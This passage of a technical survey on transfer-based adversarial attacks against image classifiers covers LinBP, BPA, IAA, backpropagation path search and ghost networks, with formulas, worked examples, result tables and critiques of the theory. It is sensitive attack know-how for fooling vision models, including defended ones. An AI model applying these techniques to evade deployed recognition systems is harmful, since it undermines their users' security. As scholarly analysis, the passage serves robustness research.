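g = W₁ᵀM₁ · … · W_{k−1}ᵀM_{k−1} · W_kᵀ · W_{k+1}ᵀ · … · W_Lᵀ · ∇J at f(x)

The attacker uses g in place of the gradient in FGSM, I-FGSM or another attack.

At any given image, the linearized network without fine-tuning has almost the same gradient as LinBP. In this formula, the weight matrices and surviving masks are the same, and only the last factor differs, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores. (In a real VGG-19, the max-pooling layers may also pick different positions.) With the usual cross-entropy loss, this factor is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. It determines which wrong classes the attack promotes and how strongly. LinBP takes these probabilities from the accurate network, so the attack probably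 favours wrong classes to which other accurate networks also assign relatively high probabilities. This would explain why LinBP's FGSM examples fooled the WRN almost twice as often as those from the linearized network, at 55.6% against 28.7%.

With I-FGSM, LinBP also came within one percentage point of the best fine-tuned network on all three targets. An attacker can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a more linear surrogate by changing only the backward pass. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Backward Propagation Attack, see LinBP as a way to recover gradient that the ReLUs cut off. In their tests on a ResNet-50, transfer improved gradually as they replaced a larger random share of the zeros in the ReLU derivatives with ones, and it was best when they replaced them all.

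LinBP removes the ReLU masks from layer k onwards, so the product W_kᵀ · … · W_Lᵀ is the same for every image. In the backward pass, each class therefore has one fixed set of weights over the features that enter layer k, as in a linear classifier. For those layers, LinBP replaces the many local linear functions of a ReLU network with a single global one, much like the shared classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

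### Rescaling the residual module

In a residual block, the module computes B · σ(Az) and the skip connection adds z. The derivative of the block is 1 + BMA, where M is the mask, and dropping the mask gives 1 + BA. In late layers, few units may be on, in which case the mask removes most of the module's gradient. Dropping the mask can then make the module's contribution much larger, while the skip connection's contribution stays the same.

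For a rough estimate, suppose that only a tenth of the hidden units are on, and that the units' contributions are independent and similar in size. Removing the mask then makes the module's gradient about √10, or 3.2, times as long. Over eight such blocks, the route through all the modules gains a factor of 10,000 relative to the route that uses only skip connections. SGM does the opposite, and the SGM experiments suggest that this gain would harm transfer.

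Guo and colleagues therefore shrink the linearized module back to its original size. They use the derivative 1 + αBA, with

α = ‖BMA‖₂ / ‖BA‖₂

The attacker computes a separate α for each block during the attack and does not have to tune it. If every unit in a block is on, the mask changes nothing and α is 1.

In the two-pixel network from the first section, the mask deleted a 1 at the first hidden unit, and the module contributed (2, 2) to the gradient. LinBP keeps the 1, which adds (1, −2) and changes the module's contribution to (3, 0). The lengths of these two vectors are √8 and 3, so α is about 0.94. Adding the skip connection's part gives

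(1, −1) + 0.94 · (3, 0) ≈ (3.83, −1)

FGSM with a step of 0.1 now moves the image to (1.1, 0.9), as it did under SGM with γ = 0.2. SGM flipped the sign of the second pixel's gradient by shrinking the module's +2, whereas LinBP cancels the +2 with the −2 from the restored hidden unit.

The two methods are easy to combine, because α only restores the module's original size and SGM can then reduce it. The derivative of a block becomes

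1 + γ · α · BA

where γ is SGM's decay factor. Guo and colleagues tried γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, and both raised average transfer above that of LinBP alone.

### Results on ImageNet

For the main ImageNet experiment, Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and linearized the last eight of its 16 residual blocks. They removed only the ReLUs inside the residual modules and kept those that come after the skip connection is added. They ran I-FGSM for 300 steps of size 1/255 on 5,000 images that all five target models classify correctly. The table gives the success rates in percent at a budget of 0.05, or 12.75 out of 255.

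| Target | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with LinBP |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 27.8 | 61.0 |
| DenseNet | 51.3 | 89.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.9 | 88.7 |
| PNASNet | 25.3 | 62.7 |
| SENet | 33.9 | 76.1 |
| Average | 38.6 | 75.5 |

At a budget of 0.03, the average rose from 22.2% to 46.2%, and at 0.1 it rose from 63.1% to 96.9%. Like SGM, LinBP helped single-step FGSM much less, raising the average at 0.05 only from 36.1% to 39.5%.

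Another peer reviewer considered 0.1 too large a budget for a main result and asked for more surrogates, targeted attacks and a stronger baseline than I-FGSM. The paper's supplement covers most of these points. One set of tests used the more common budget of 16/255 and a version of PGD that adds random noise at every step. In these tests, LinBP raised the average from 59.5% to 89.8% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 44.1% to 87.3% with Inception-v3, which has no skip connections. LinBP also raised the average when the base attack already used momentum and diverse inputs.

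The targeted results are weaker. On ImageNet at 16/255, LinBP raised the average targeted success rate from 0.2% to 6.7% with ResNet-50, but only from 0.1% to 0.3% with Inception-v3. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 surrogate, it raised the rate against the hardest target, a 272-layer PyramidNet trained with heavy data augmentation, from 21.5% to 46.6%. But the rate against the WRN fell from 84.3% to 73.1%, and the rates against the ResNeXt and the DenseNet also fell. Dropping the masks evidently discards information that some targeted attacks need.

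Guo and colleagues also used LinBP examples made on ResNet-50 to attack two defended networks. An Inception network with ensemble adversarial training misclassified 31.3% of the examples at a budget of 0.05, about half the rate of the ordinary Inception-v3. A ResNet trained on PGD examples made on itself had error rates of 37.1%, 39.9% and 48.6% at budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. These rates include mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the rise of 11.5 points from the smallest to the largest budget is better evidence of the attack's effect. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues list LinBP among the early changes that substantially improve transfer, but caution that success against ordinary networks does not always carry over to defended ones.

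### Choosing where to start

The attacker has to choose k, the first layer whose mask LinBP ignores. A k near the output leaves the gradient almost unchanged, while k = 1 removes every mask. Guo and colleagues varied k in VGG-19 and ResNet-50, tested the resulting attacks on three targets, and found that success depended on k. They took the values for their main experiments from a guideline for a different attack, which maximizes the disturbance at one hidden layer. They offer no way to derive the best k from the surrogate.

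The formula shows why k = 1 is risky. Every factor except the last is then a fixed weight matrix, so in a plain network the gradient depends on the image only through the predicted probabilities. Two cat pictures with the same predicted probabilities would get the same perturbation, even if one cat is on the left and the other on the right. The masks of the early layers contain the information about what is where in the picture, and a larger k keeps them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbations transfer between images to some extent, so even this perturbation might not fail completely.

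As with SGM's γ, the attacker can tune k on a second network.

### Beating the true gradient on the surrogate

Although LinBP uses a wrong derivative, FGSM fooled the VGG-19 surrogate itself on 92.5% of images with LinBP and 66.7% with the true gradient, at a budget of 0.03. Guo and colleagues suggest that LinBP can be seen as a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Attackers use BPDA against defences that include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. They approximate the gradient of the defence using a differentiable substitute (*S2O*, 2026). In LinBP, the operation is the ReLU and the substitute is the identity function.

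A ReLU, unlike rounding, has a usable derivative, but an attack may take steps large enough to switch the unit on or off. For example, if the input to the two-pixel network is the image (1, 0.55) instead of (1, 1), the first hidden unit has an input of −0.1, so it is off but close to switching on. The true gradient still has the signs (+, +), and LinBP still gives (+, −).

| FGSM step | Rise in loss, true gradient | Rise in loss, LinBP |
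|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The true gradient does better with the small step, as it must when the step is small enough. The larger LinBP step raises the first unit's input from −0.1 to 0.5, and this unit then adds to the loss, an effect that the true gradient does not capture.

LinBP has the opposite flaw, because it treats every unit as on, including units so far below zero that no permitted change could switch them on. Whether this does more harm than the masks depends on the network and on the attacker's goal. In the targeted test with Inception-v3 at 16/255, PGD with the true gradient produced the chosen class on Inception-v3 itself 99.98% of the time, compared with only 4.3% for PGD with LinBP. On ResNet-50, the same kind of attack with LinBP still succeeded 99.2% of the time. The BPDA comparison shows how a wrong derivative can help, but gives no way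 to predict when it will.

### What the convergence theory proves

Li, Guo and colleagues study LinBP mathematically in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*. They consider a network with one hidden layer, Vσ(Wx), whose weights are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They also assume that an optimal adversarial example x* exists. The attack tries to reach it by reducing the squared difference between the network's outputs at the current image x and at x*:

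J(x) = ½ · ‖Vσ(Wx) − Vσ(Wx*)‖²

Averaged over the random weights, and leaving out a constant that both share, the two gradients are

- ordinary backpropagation: (x − x*) + (1/π) · (Θ · x* − sin Θ · (‖x*‖ / ‖x‖) · x)
- LinBP: x − x*

where Θ is the angle between x and x* in radians. The attack subtracts the gradient, so on average LinBP moves x straight towards x*. Ordinary backpropagation adds an error that depends on the angle. If x and x* have equal length and are at right angles, the ordinary gradient is about 0.68x − 0.5x*, so the pull towards x* is only half as strong. Half of the hidden units that x* would switch on are off at x, and the mask deletes their contribution.

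Li and colleagues' main theorem, derived from these averages, is that after any number of steps, the expected distance to x*, summed over all pixels, is no larger with LinBP than with ordinary backpropagation. The theorem requires a small step size, and for every pixel the accumulated error term must stay smaller than the distance that would remain without it. This condition is easier to meet over a few steps than over many. The proof also uses the average gradient at each step, whereas a real attack uses the same fixed weights throughout.

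A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the starting image and x* are drawn independently, so they are usually far apart, whereas in a real attack they are close together. For two images of equal length separated by a small angle Θ, the formulas imply that the ordinary gradient is approximately (1 − Θ/π) times the LinBP gradient. If the perturbation is a tenth as long as the image, Θ is about 0.1. The ordinary gradient is then only about 3% shorter and points in almost the same direction, so switching to LinBP would hardly change an attack that uses only the gradient's signs.

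LinBP has a much larger effect in the experiments on trained networks. Li and colleagues attacked four CIFAR-10 networks with I-FGSM, normalizing each step so that LinBP could not benefit from its longer gradients. After five steps at a budget of 0.05, the success rate on VGG-16 was 71.4% with ordinary backpropagation and 97.8% with LinBP. The rates on DenseNet-161 were 58.3% and 82.6%. Most of this gap must come from something the theory leaves out, perhaps the many masked layers of a deep network or the structure of trained weights.

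### Convergence is not transfer

Each of these attacks targeted the network that supplied the gradient, and the theorem also involves only one network, so it cannot show that LinBP's examples fool an unseen target. Faster progress on the surrogate does not necessarily improve transfer, since in the first section's results some iterative attacks fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM but transferred less.

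The ImageNet results are also evidence against speed as the explanation. Li and colleagues found that both kinds of backpropagation fooled the CIFAR-10 networks 100% of the time after 500 steps, so ordinary backpropagation does catch up on the surrogate. In the ImageNet experiment, both had reached 100% on ResNet-50 after 300 steps, yet LinBP's examples fooled the other networks almost twice as often. LinBP must have led to a different kind of perturbation, because if it had only reached the same one sooner, it would have lost its advantage by then.

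*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* proposes one such difference, the smaller interactions described earlier for SGM. It proves that LinBP perturbations have smaller interactions than ordinary iterative perturbations of the same length. The proof covers two-class classification with infinitely many tiny steps, and ignores the sign and clipping operations. The paper also reports that perturbations with smaller interactions transferred better between ResNets and DenseNets in a test on 50 ImageNet images. That test varied the settings of an ordinary gradient attack and did not use LinBP.

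The proof also assumes that the attack does not significantly change which ReLUs are on, whereas the BPDA explanation relies on such changes. Smaller interactions therefore cannot explain the jump in the two-pixel example, and they would have to help transfer even when no hidden unit switches on.

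## Smoother derivatives and searched backward rules

LinBP treats every hidden unit in the chosen layers as if it were on, however negative its input. The Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) instead uses a derivative that depends on how close each unit is to switching. Unlike LinBP, it also changes the backward rule of max-pooling. People designed the rules in both methods, while later methods search for good rules automatically.

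### Testing whether missing gradient harms transfer

Wang, Tong and He, who proposed BPA, call the zeros that ReLU and max-pooling put into the gradient "truncation". They hypothesize that truncation weakens the link between the input gradient and the loss, and that this makes adversarial examples transfer less well. They tested this on ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 8/255, half the usual size. Six of their nine target models had ordinary training, and three had ensemble adversarial training.

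One test added more zeros to the gradient by deleting a random share of its entries as it passed from the third stage of the network back to the second. Deleting half of the entries lowered MI-FGSM's average success rate from 26.7% to 25.2%, and deleting 90% lowered it to 20.1%. When every entry was deleted, no gradient reached the image and the rate dropped to about 1%.

Losing half of the gradient therefore made a difference of only 1.5 percentage points. Random deletion also doesn't imitate a ReLU well. The rest of the backward pass is linear, so if each entry is kept with probability one half, the average gradient at the image is half the original and points in the same direction. Random deletion only adds noise, and momentum averages some of it out over the ten steps. A ReLU deletes the gradient entries of the same units at every step while they stay off, which can change the average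 direction.

In the other, more direct test, Wang, Tong and He replaced a random share of the zeros in the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling with ones. The table shows average success rates in percent, again with MI-FGSM.

| Share of zeros replaced | ReLU, all nine targets | Max-pooling, all nine | Max-pooling, six ordinary | Max-pooling, three defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 26.7 | 33.5 | 13.0 |
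| 0.3 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 37.3 | 17.7 |
| 0.5 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 34.9 | 17.8 |
| All | 32.3 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 18.2 |

For ReLU, the results support the hypothesis. Wang, Tong and He describe replacing all the zeros as the best setting, but the gain is already complete when half are replaced, so an attacker apparently doesn't need to treat every inactive unit as active.

The pooling results are harder to explain by truncation. The average success rate peaks when about 30% of the zeros in the pooling derivative are replaced with ones, and with all of them replaced it is slightly below that of ordinary backpropagation. The drop comes entirely from the ordinary targets, while the defended ones become easier to fool. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, close to the input, and setting its whole derivative to one blurs the gradient by spreading each window's gradient evenly over the window. The translation-invariant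 attack also blurs the gradient, and it did well against the same kind of defended network in the SGM experiments, so blurring may explain why the defended targets become easier to fool.

The pooling gain also disappears without momentum. With PGD, replacing 30% of the zeros left the average at 17.6%, the same as with the standard rule. Removing zeros is evidently not enough, and the replacement values also matter.

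### BPA's two rules

For ReLU, BPA borrows the derivative of a smooth activation function called SiLU, which multiplies its input z by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The forward pass keeps the ReLU, and the backward pass uses

s(z) = σ(z) · (1 + z · (1 − σ(z)))

This factor is 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1. Below about −5 and above about 5, it is close to the ReLU's 0 and 1, so units with these inputs pass back almost the same gradient as usual. Between those points, it goes slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, rising to about 1.10 near z = 2.4 and falling to about −0.10 near z = −2.4. A unit with an input of −2.4 therefore passes back about a tenth of its gradient with the sign reversed. Wang, Tong and He chose SiLU because its derivative is smooth and reflects the size of the input, but they do not explain why a negative factor should help.

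In the two-pixel network, the hidden units have inputs of −1 and 2, for which the factors are about 0.07 and 1.09. The gradient arriving at the hidden units is (1, 2), and the factors turn it into (0.07, 2.18). The transpose of A turns that into (2.25, 2.04), and the skip connection adds (1, −1):

(2.25, 2.04) + (1, −1) ≈ (3.25, 1.04)

The ordinary gradient was (3, 1), so the signs stay the same and FGSM takes the same step as before. LinBP flipped the sign of the second pixel's gradient because it treated the first unit as fully on.

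BPA changes the gradient more when that unit is close to switching. For the image (1, 0.55), the unit's input is −0.1, its factor rises to 0.45, and the gradient at the second pixel falls to about 0.20. The ordinary gradient at that pixel stays at 1 until the unit switches on, then jumps to −1. BPA's gradient therefore includes part of this change before the unit switches.

Earlier work had combined ReLU in the forward pass with a different derivative in the backward pass. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) used a smooth approximation of ReLU to compute the weight updates when training robust networks. This raised robustness by 2.8% and accuracy by 0.6% without extra computation. *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) changed the backward rule during an attack, but only for some units. Its algorithm first finds the units that are off and whose output would raise the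 loss if it increased. The first hidden unit of the two-pixel network is one of these.

For max-pooling, BPA divides each window's gradient among all its positions using a softmax. A position with the value zᵢ receives the share

e^(t·zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t·zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the window and t is a temperature coefficient. The shares add up to one, as they do under the standard rule. Where windows overlap, a position receives the sum of its shares.

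For a window holding 3, 7, 1 and 5, t = 1 gives shares of 0.016, 0.865, 0.002 and 0.117, in that order. With t = 10, the 7 receives all but about two billionths of the gradient, which is practically the standard rule. The shares depend on the product of t and the values, so the right t depends on how large the values in the layer are. If the window holds 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5, t = 10 gives the same shares that t = 1 gave for the larger values, and t = 1 spreads the gradient fairly evenly, with 0.33 for the largest value and 0.18 for the smallest. This may be why Wang, Tong and He use t = 10 for ResNet-50 and t = 1 for VGG-19.

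On ResNet-50, success rose with t and levelled off at around 10, in tests that went only up to 15. At a high enough t the rule becomes ordinary max-pooling, so its benefit must eventually disappear.

### What each rule contributes

Wang, Tong and He applied the two rules one at a time to separate their effects. They changed the ReLUs only in the last eight residual blocks, as LinBP does. The table gives success rates in percent for attacks from ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

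| Backward rule | PGD → DenseNet | PGD → Inception-v3 | PGD, average of nine | MI-FGSM, average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.9 | 16.3 | 17.6 | 26.9 |
| SiLU derivative only | 62.8 | 29.4 | 31.0 | 40.1 |
| Softmax pooling only | 44.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 34.4 |
| Both | 70.7 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 47.0 |

The SiLU derivative helps more, but changing the single pooling layer also helps considerably. With PGD, using both rules raises the average by slightly more than the sum of their separate gains, so they seem to correct different problems.

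With PGD, LinBP averaged 29.3% on the same nine targets, only 1.7 points less than the SiLU derivative alone. LinBP removes all the zeros from the ReLU derivative, so it should have done better if the zeros themselves were the problem. BPA passes back little or nothing from units well below zero, so its result suggests that the units near the switching point matter most. The comparison isn't clean, though, because LinBP also rescales the residual modules.

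The gap between the methods is much wider on VGG-19. PGD fooled DenseNet on 25.8% of images with the standard rule, 27.6% with LinBP and 48.0% with BPA. VGG-19 has five max-pooling layers, and LinBP doesn't change how gradients pass through them. BPA also did better in targeted attacks from VGG-19, with a success rate of 19.4% against DenseNet, compared with 3.8% for the standard rule and 3.4% for LinBP.

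Wang, Tong and He also tried to measure truncation's effect on the surrogate. They define the "relevance" of a gradient as the rise in the loss after a small step along it, divided by the step size. Across 1,000 images, BPA's relevance was 240.5 and that of ordinary backpropagation was 149.2. The definition does not correct for the gradient's length, so a longer vector scores higher even if its direction is no better. In the two-pixel network, the relevance is 10 for the ordinary gradient and 10.8 for BPA's, yet both produce the same FGSM step. When the two gradients are scaled to equal length, BPA's does very slightly worse. The measurement is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, and it concerns only the surrogate's loss.

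Adding BPA to SGM raised the PGD success rate against DenseNet from 70.7% to 77.7%. BPA needs ReLU or max-pooling layers, so it does not directly apply to transformers.

### A score for leaving the data distribution

An attacker who searches automatically for a backward rule needs a score to maximize. The attacker can't measure the natural score, success against the target, so *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Sun and Li, 2022) proposes a substitute based on how typical an image is of its class.

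They noticed that some images fool several networks when a little random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better than those made from others. They hypothesized that such images lie where the data distribution has low density, so networks saw few similar images in training and learned to classify them poorly. If so, an attack that moves an image towards lower density should make many networks misclassify it.

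To measure this, let p(x|y) be the density of images x in class y. The gradient of log p(x|y) points towards images that are more typical of the class. The alignment between the adversarial attack and the intrinsic attack (AAI) averages, over labelled images, how far the attack gradient points the opposite way:

AAI = −E[ ⟨∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂, ∇ₓ log p(x|y)⟩ ]

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and dividing by the norm removes the effect of the gradient's length. A high AAI means that raising the surrogate's loss also tends to make the image less typical. Wang, Mo and colleagues, who use AAI to analyse SGM, omit the minus sign from the formula, but their description requires it.

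If the images of a class form a round Gaussian cloud with mean m and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the gradient of log p at x is m − x. An image then contributes the inner product of the unit attack direction with x − m. In the two-pixel network at x = (1, 1), the ordinary gradient was (3, 1) and SGM with γ = 0.2 gave (1.4, −0.6). Their contributions depend on where the mean is:

| Class mean m | Ordinary gradient | SGM |
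|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| (0, 0) | 1.26 | 0.53 |

The same change to the gradient can therefore raise or lower AAI, depending on the data. To do well on AAI, a backward rule has to suit the data distribution as well as the surrogate.

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, but AAI can do without it. Write h(x) for the unit attack direction. Integration by parts, which assumes that the density fades to zero far from the data, gives

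AAI = E[ div h(x) ]

The divergence, div h, measures how much the attack directions at neighbouring images spread apart. It equals the average of vᵀ(∂h/∂x)v over random Gaussian vectors v, so the attacker can estimate it from the surrogate and a set of labelled images, without a second network.

In a ReLU network, though, h jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. The derivative at an image does not reflect these jumps, so the estimate would miss them. A smooth activation function avoids this problem.

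### The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack

Zhu, Sun and Li use AAI to tune the surrogate. Their Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) smooths the activation function and reduces the influence of the later layers of an ordinary trained network. According to the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it replaces ReLU with SoftPlus,

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

and multiplies the residual function by a factor that plays the same role as SGM's γ. SoftPlus approaches ReLU as β grows, and its derivative is σ(βz).

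Bayesian optimization chooses β and the factor. This search method suits problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far, uses it to pick a promising new setting, and updates it with the result.

The two changes can reinforce each other. In the two-pixel network with β = 1, the hidden units have derivatives of 0.27 and 0.88, and the residual module contributes about (2.03, 1.22) to the gradient. The skip connection contributes −1 at the second pixel, so SGM flips the sign of the gradient there with any γ below about 0.82. With the ordinary ReLU derivative, γ must be below 0.5.

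*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* describes IAA differently from the benchmark, as fine-tuning a SoftPlus network and then attacking it. It argues that one-step perturbations made on the tuned network have smaller interactions. The original paper's summary describes modifying "a given normal model", which fits the benchmark's account better.

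Zhu, Sun and Li report that IAA improves transfer in every case they tested. This doesn't establish AAI as the reason, because IAA smooths the activations and weakens the residual modules, and similar changes in BPA and SGM improve transfer without computing AAI. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) extends the hypothesis to targeted attacks, where the attacker should move the image out of its own class's distribution and into that of the chosen class.

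### What the AAI proposition says about SGM

Wang, Mo and colleagues prove that SGM can raise AAI in a small model. The model has two inputs and two outputs, and consists of a single residual block:

ŷ = x + g(x)

The loss is a hinge loss on one class, which falls as that class's score rises and is zero once the score reaches 1. The proposition states that some γ between 0 and 1 gives SGM an AAI at least as high as that of the ordinary gradient, provided that two conditions hold for all images in the data distribution:

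- The derivative of the residual module must have a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most 1.
- The second derivatives of g with respect to a single input must not be negative, and must not exceed the mixed second derivative with respect to both inputs.

The first condition limits how strongly the module can affect the output. The two-pixel network used here has the required shape, but its module has the derivative [[2, 2], [0, 0]] at x = (1, 1). The norm of this derivative is 2.83, which exceeds the limit, so the proposition does not cover this network.

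The curvature condition is unusual because it requires that, at every image, the two inputs interact at least as strongly as either one curves the output alone. A ReLU module satisfies it trivially, because its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. But the unit attack direction for such a module is constant between switching points, so both values of AAI in the divergence formula are zero for every γ. The proposition then holds as an equality and gives no reason to prefer SGM.

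Even where the proposition applies, it guarantees only that a suitable γ exists. That γ could be 0.99, far above the values that work best in the experiments. The proposition also compares alignment, so applying it to transfer requires the separate hypothesis that better alignment means better transfer. Wang, Mo and colleagues call it one type of explanation for a specific setting.

### Searching through whole backward passes

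SGM has one number to tune and IAA has two. *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives each of many layers its own weight and uses a search to set all the weights together. It also extends the idea to convolutions, which the earlier methods leave unchanged.

Their rule for convolutions, SkipConv, splits a trained kernel k into a fixed "skip" kernel I and the remainder k − I. Convolution is linear, so running both parts and adding the results gives the original output. In the backward pass the remainder gets a weight γ between 0 and 1, which gives the effective kernel

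I + γ(k − I) = γk + (1 − γ)I

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary kernel. The skip kernel has a one at its centre for every pair of input and output channels and zeros elsewhere, so at γ = 0 every input channel receives the same gradient, the sum over all output channels. The ones can outweigh the ordinary kernel's weights. For example, with a central weight of 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the effective weight is 0.018 + 0.1 = 0.118, where the 0.1 comes from the skip kernel.

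In the forward pass, the remainder exactly cancels SkipConv's skip kernel, so the kernel carries no information that the trained network uses, unlike a ResNet's skip connection. Any other kernel could replace it in the same formula, so SkipConv has to be justified by how well it works.

The search also covers SGM's decay factor, which now has a separate value for each residual module, and a version of LinBP for the activations. The LinBP version uses the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Treating the last term as a constant in the backward pass makes the derivative 1 everywhere without changing the output. LinBP's rescaling factor requires the weights of the neighbouring layers, so Xu and colleagues replace it with an estimate that needs less computation, based on the number of active units.

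The original and added routes form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way connections without loops. In this method, a "path" is one complete assignment of weights to the graph, which defines one backward rule for the whole surrogate.

### How the search scores a path

The attacker needs a second network as a validation model, and Xu and colleagues use VGG19 in their main experiments. To score a path, they use its gradient to take one FGSM step on each of 256 images, then count how many of the altered images VGG19 misclassifies. Bayesian optimization then proposes the next path. After 2,000 trials, they keep the best path and use it for the full attack on all targets.

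Scoring paths with a single step is risky, since SGM and LinBP help FGSM much less than they help iterative attacks. To support single-step scoring, Xu and colleagues compared two paths whose success rates differed by 5 points on the test set, and found that a gap remained at every attack length from one step to ten. This comparison covers only one pair of paths, so it is not much evidence that single-step scores can rank 2,000 of them reliably.

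The number of images also limits the search. By their own significance test, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 200 images when success is near 50%, and detecting a 5-point difference takes nearly 770. Although they found that samples of 200 to 300 images usually ranked the two test paths correctly, the winner among 2,000 noisy scores probably scored well partly by luck. Only results on other images and networks can show how good it is.

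Xu and colleagues estimate that the search takes about 20 times as much computation as a ten-step attack on 1,000 images. The attacker runs the search once per surrogate and can then reuse the path for any number of images.

### Results on networks outside the search

The table gives success rates in percent with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The defended networks had ensemble adversarial training, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

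| Target | I-FGSM | SGM | IAA | Path search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 51.0 | 82.8 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| SENet-154 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 23.5 | 53.2 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 18.7 | 43.3 | 58.3 | 77.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.1 | 11.7 | – | 50.3 |
| Defended Inception-v3 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 43.3 | 59.3 |
| Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | 5.7 | 20.8 | 26.8 | 44.7 |

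The search used none of these targets, so the path chosen on VGG19 works beyond VGG19. Its lead over IAA is small on the easiest targets and large on the hardest ones. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, the two methods are within about 3 points of each other on most ordinary targets, but path search is again about 16 points ahead on average against the defended networks.

The comparison with the other methods is less reliable because Xu and colleagues copied those methods' results from the original papers instead of rerunning the attacks under identical conditions. Path search also had access to VGG19, which could have served as a second surrogate. A simple attack on VGG19 and ResNet-152 together fooled Inception-v3 on only 27.6% of images, and a more refined ensemble attack reached 43.5%. The extra network was therefore far more useful for choosing the backward rule than for supplying gradients.

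Further experiments with ResNet-50 as the surrogate show where the gains come from. Searching only over SGM's decay factors gave an average success rate of 57.4% on ordinary targets and 23.8% on defended ones. Searching only over SkipConv weights gave 76.2% and 38.3%, and the full search gave 90.4% and 66.6%. Randomly sampled paths gave 33.3% and 20.3%, so most backward rules in this space are poor. Bayesian optimization may still not be necessary, because picking the best of 2,000 random paths might also work well.

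The search shrinks the gradient most through the last modules, near the output. IAA also weakens the later layers, and in the first SGM experiment Wu and colleagues improved transfer by skipping only the last two residual modules. In the middle of the network the chosen weights look irregular, but the search never skips several neighbouring layers at once, which would discard much of the information about the image. A single γ for all modules cannot reproduce these differences between modules.

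### The choice of validation network

Xu and colleagues also repeated the ResNet-50 search with other validation networks. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Validation network | Ordinary targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the surrogate itself | 87.8 | 60.5 |
| VGG19 | 90.4 | 66.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 91.1 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.1 | 67.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.0 | 72.5 |

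The averages for ordinary targets may include the validation network in some rows, which would inflate them slightly. None of the searches used the defended networks, and on those the choice of validation network makes a difference of up to 12 points. An attacker cannot know in advance which validation network will work best for a hidden target. The main results used VGG19, which was not the best option here, so they do not depend on a lucky choice.

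The first row is the most surprising because the path chosen by scoring on the surrogate itself transferred almost as well as the others, although such scoring should favour rules that exploit the surrogate's peculiarities. Xu and colleagues suggest that the one-step score limits overfitting. Similarly, LinBP's single large steps beat the true gradient on the surrogate, and its examples also transfer better. If the result holds for other surrogates, an attacker could search for a backward rule with only one network and a few hundred labelled images.

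Those images came from ImageNet, and the networks in the search and all the targets were trained on it. The experiments show that a path can carry over to other architectures and to defended networks, but they do not include a target trained on different photographs or different classes.

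## Ghost networks: random variants of one surrogate

Xu and colleagues needed a second network only to score backward rules. Attackers more often use extra networks by attacking all of them at once, in the hope that an image that fools several networks will also fool the target. This is expensive, because they first have to train several accurate networks and then run every one of them at every step. Even competition entries generally combined at most ten networks, according to Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*. (This is a different team from the one that analysed LinBP's convergence.)

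Li and colleagues instead make random variants of a single trained network while the attack runs. They call these variants ghost networks because the attacker never trains or stores them. They make the variants in one of two ways, depending on whether the network has skip connections.

### Dropout erosion

Dropout, the random zeroing of internal values, normally runs only during training, where it teaches a network not to depend on any one value. For networks without skip connections, Li and colleagues insert dropout into every block during the attack. If zᵢ is the output of layer i and fᵢ₊₁ is the next layer, the ghost network computes

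zᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ₊₁(rᵢ ∗ zᵢ / (1 − Λ))

Here rᵢ is a random list of zeros and ones, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of rᵢ is zero with probability Λ, the erosion magnitude. Dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the layer's average input the same. With Λ = 0.1, a hundred values of 1 become about ninety values of 1.11, which still add up to about 100.

The backward pass uses the same random numbers. If g is the gradient at zᵢ₊₁, the gradient at zᵢ is

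(rᵢ / (1 − Λ)) ∗ (f′ᵢ₊₁ᵀ · g)

with the derivative f′ taken at the eroded input. A value that dropped out receives no gradient, and the others receive slightly more than usual.

Suppose dropout with Λ = 0.1 acts on the hidden values (0, 2) in the two-pixel network. The first unit is already off. Dropout keeps the second unit in nine draws out of ten, and the total gradient is then (1, −1) + (2, 2)/0.9, or about (3.2, 1.2). Otherwise, only the skip connection's (1, −1) remains, so the sign at the second pixel flips. The average over all draws is (3, 1), the ordinary gradient.

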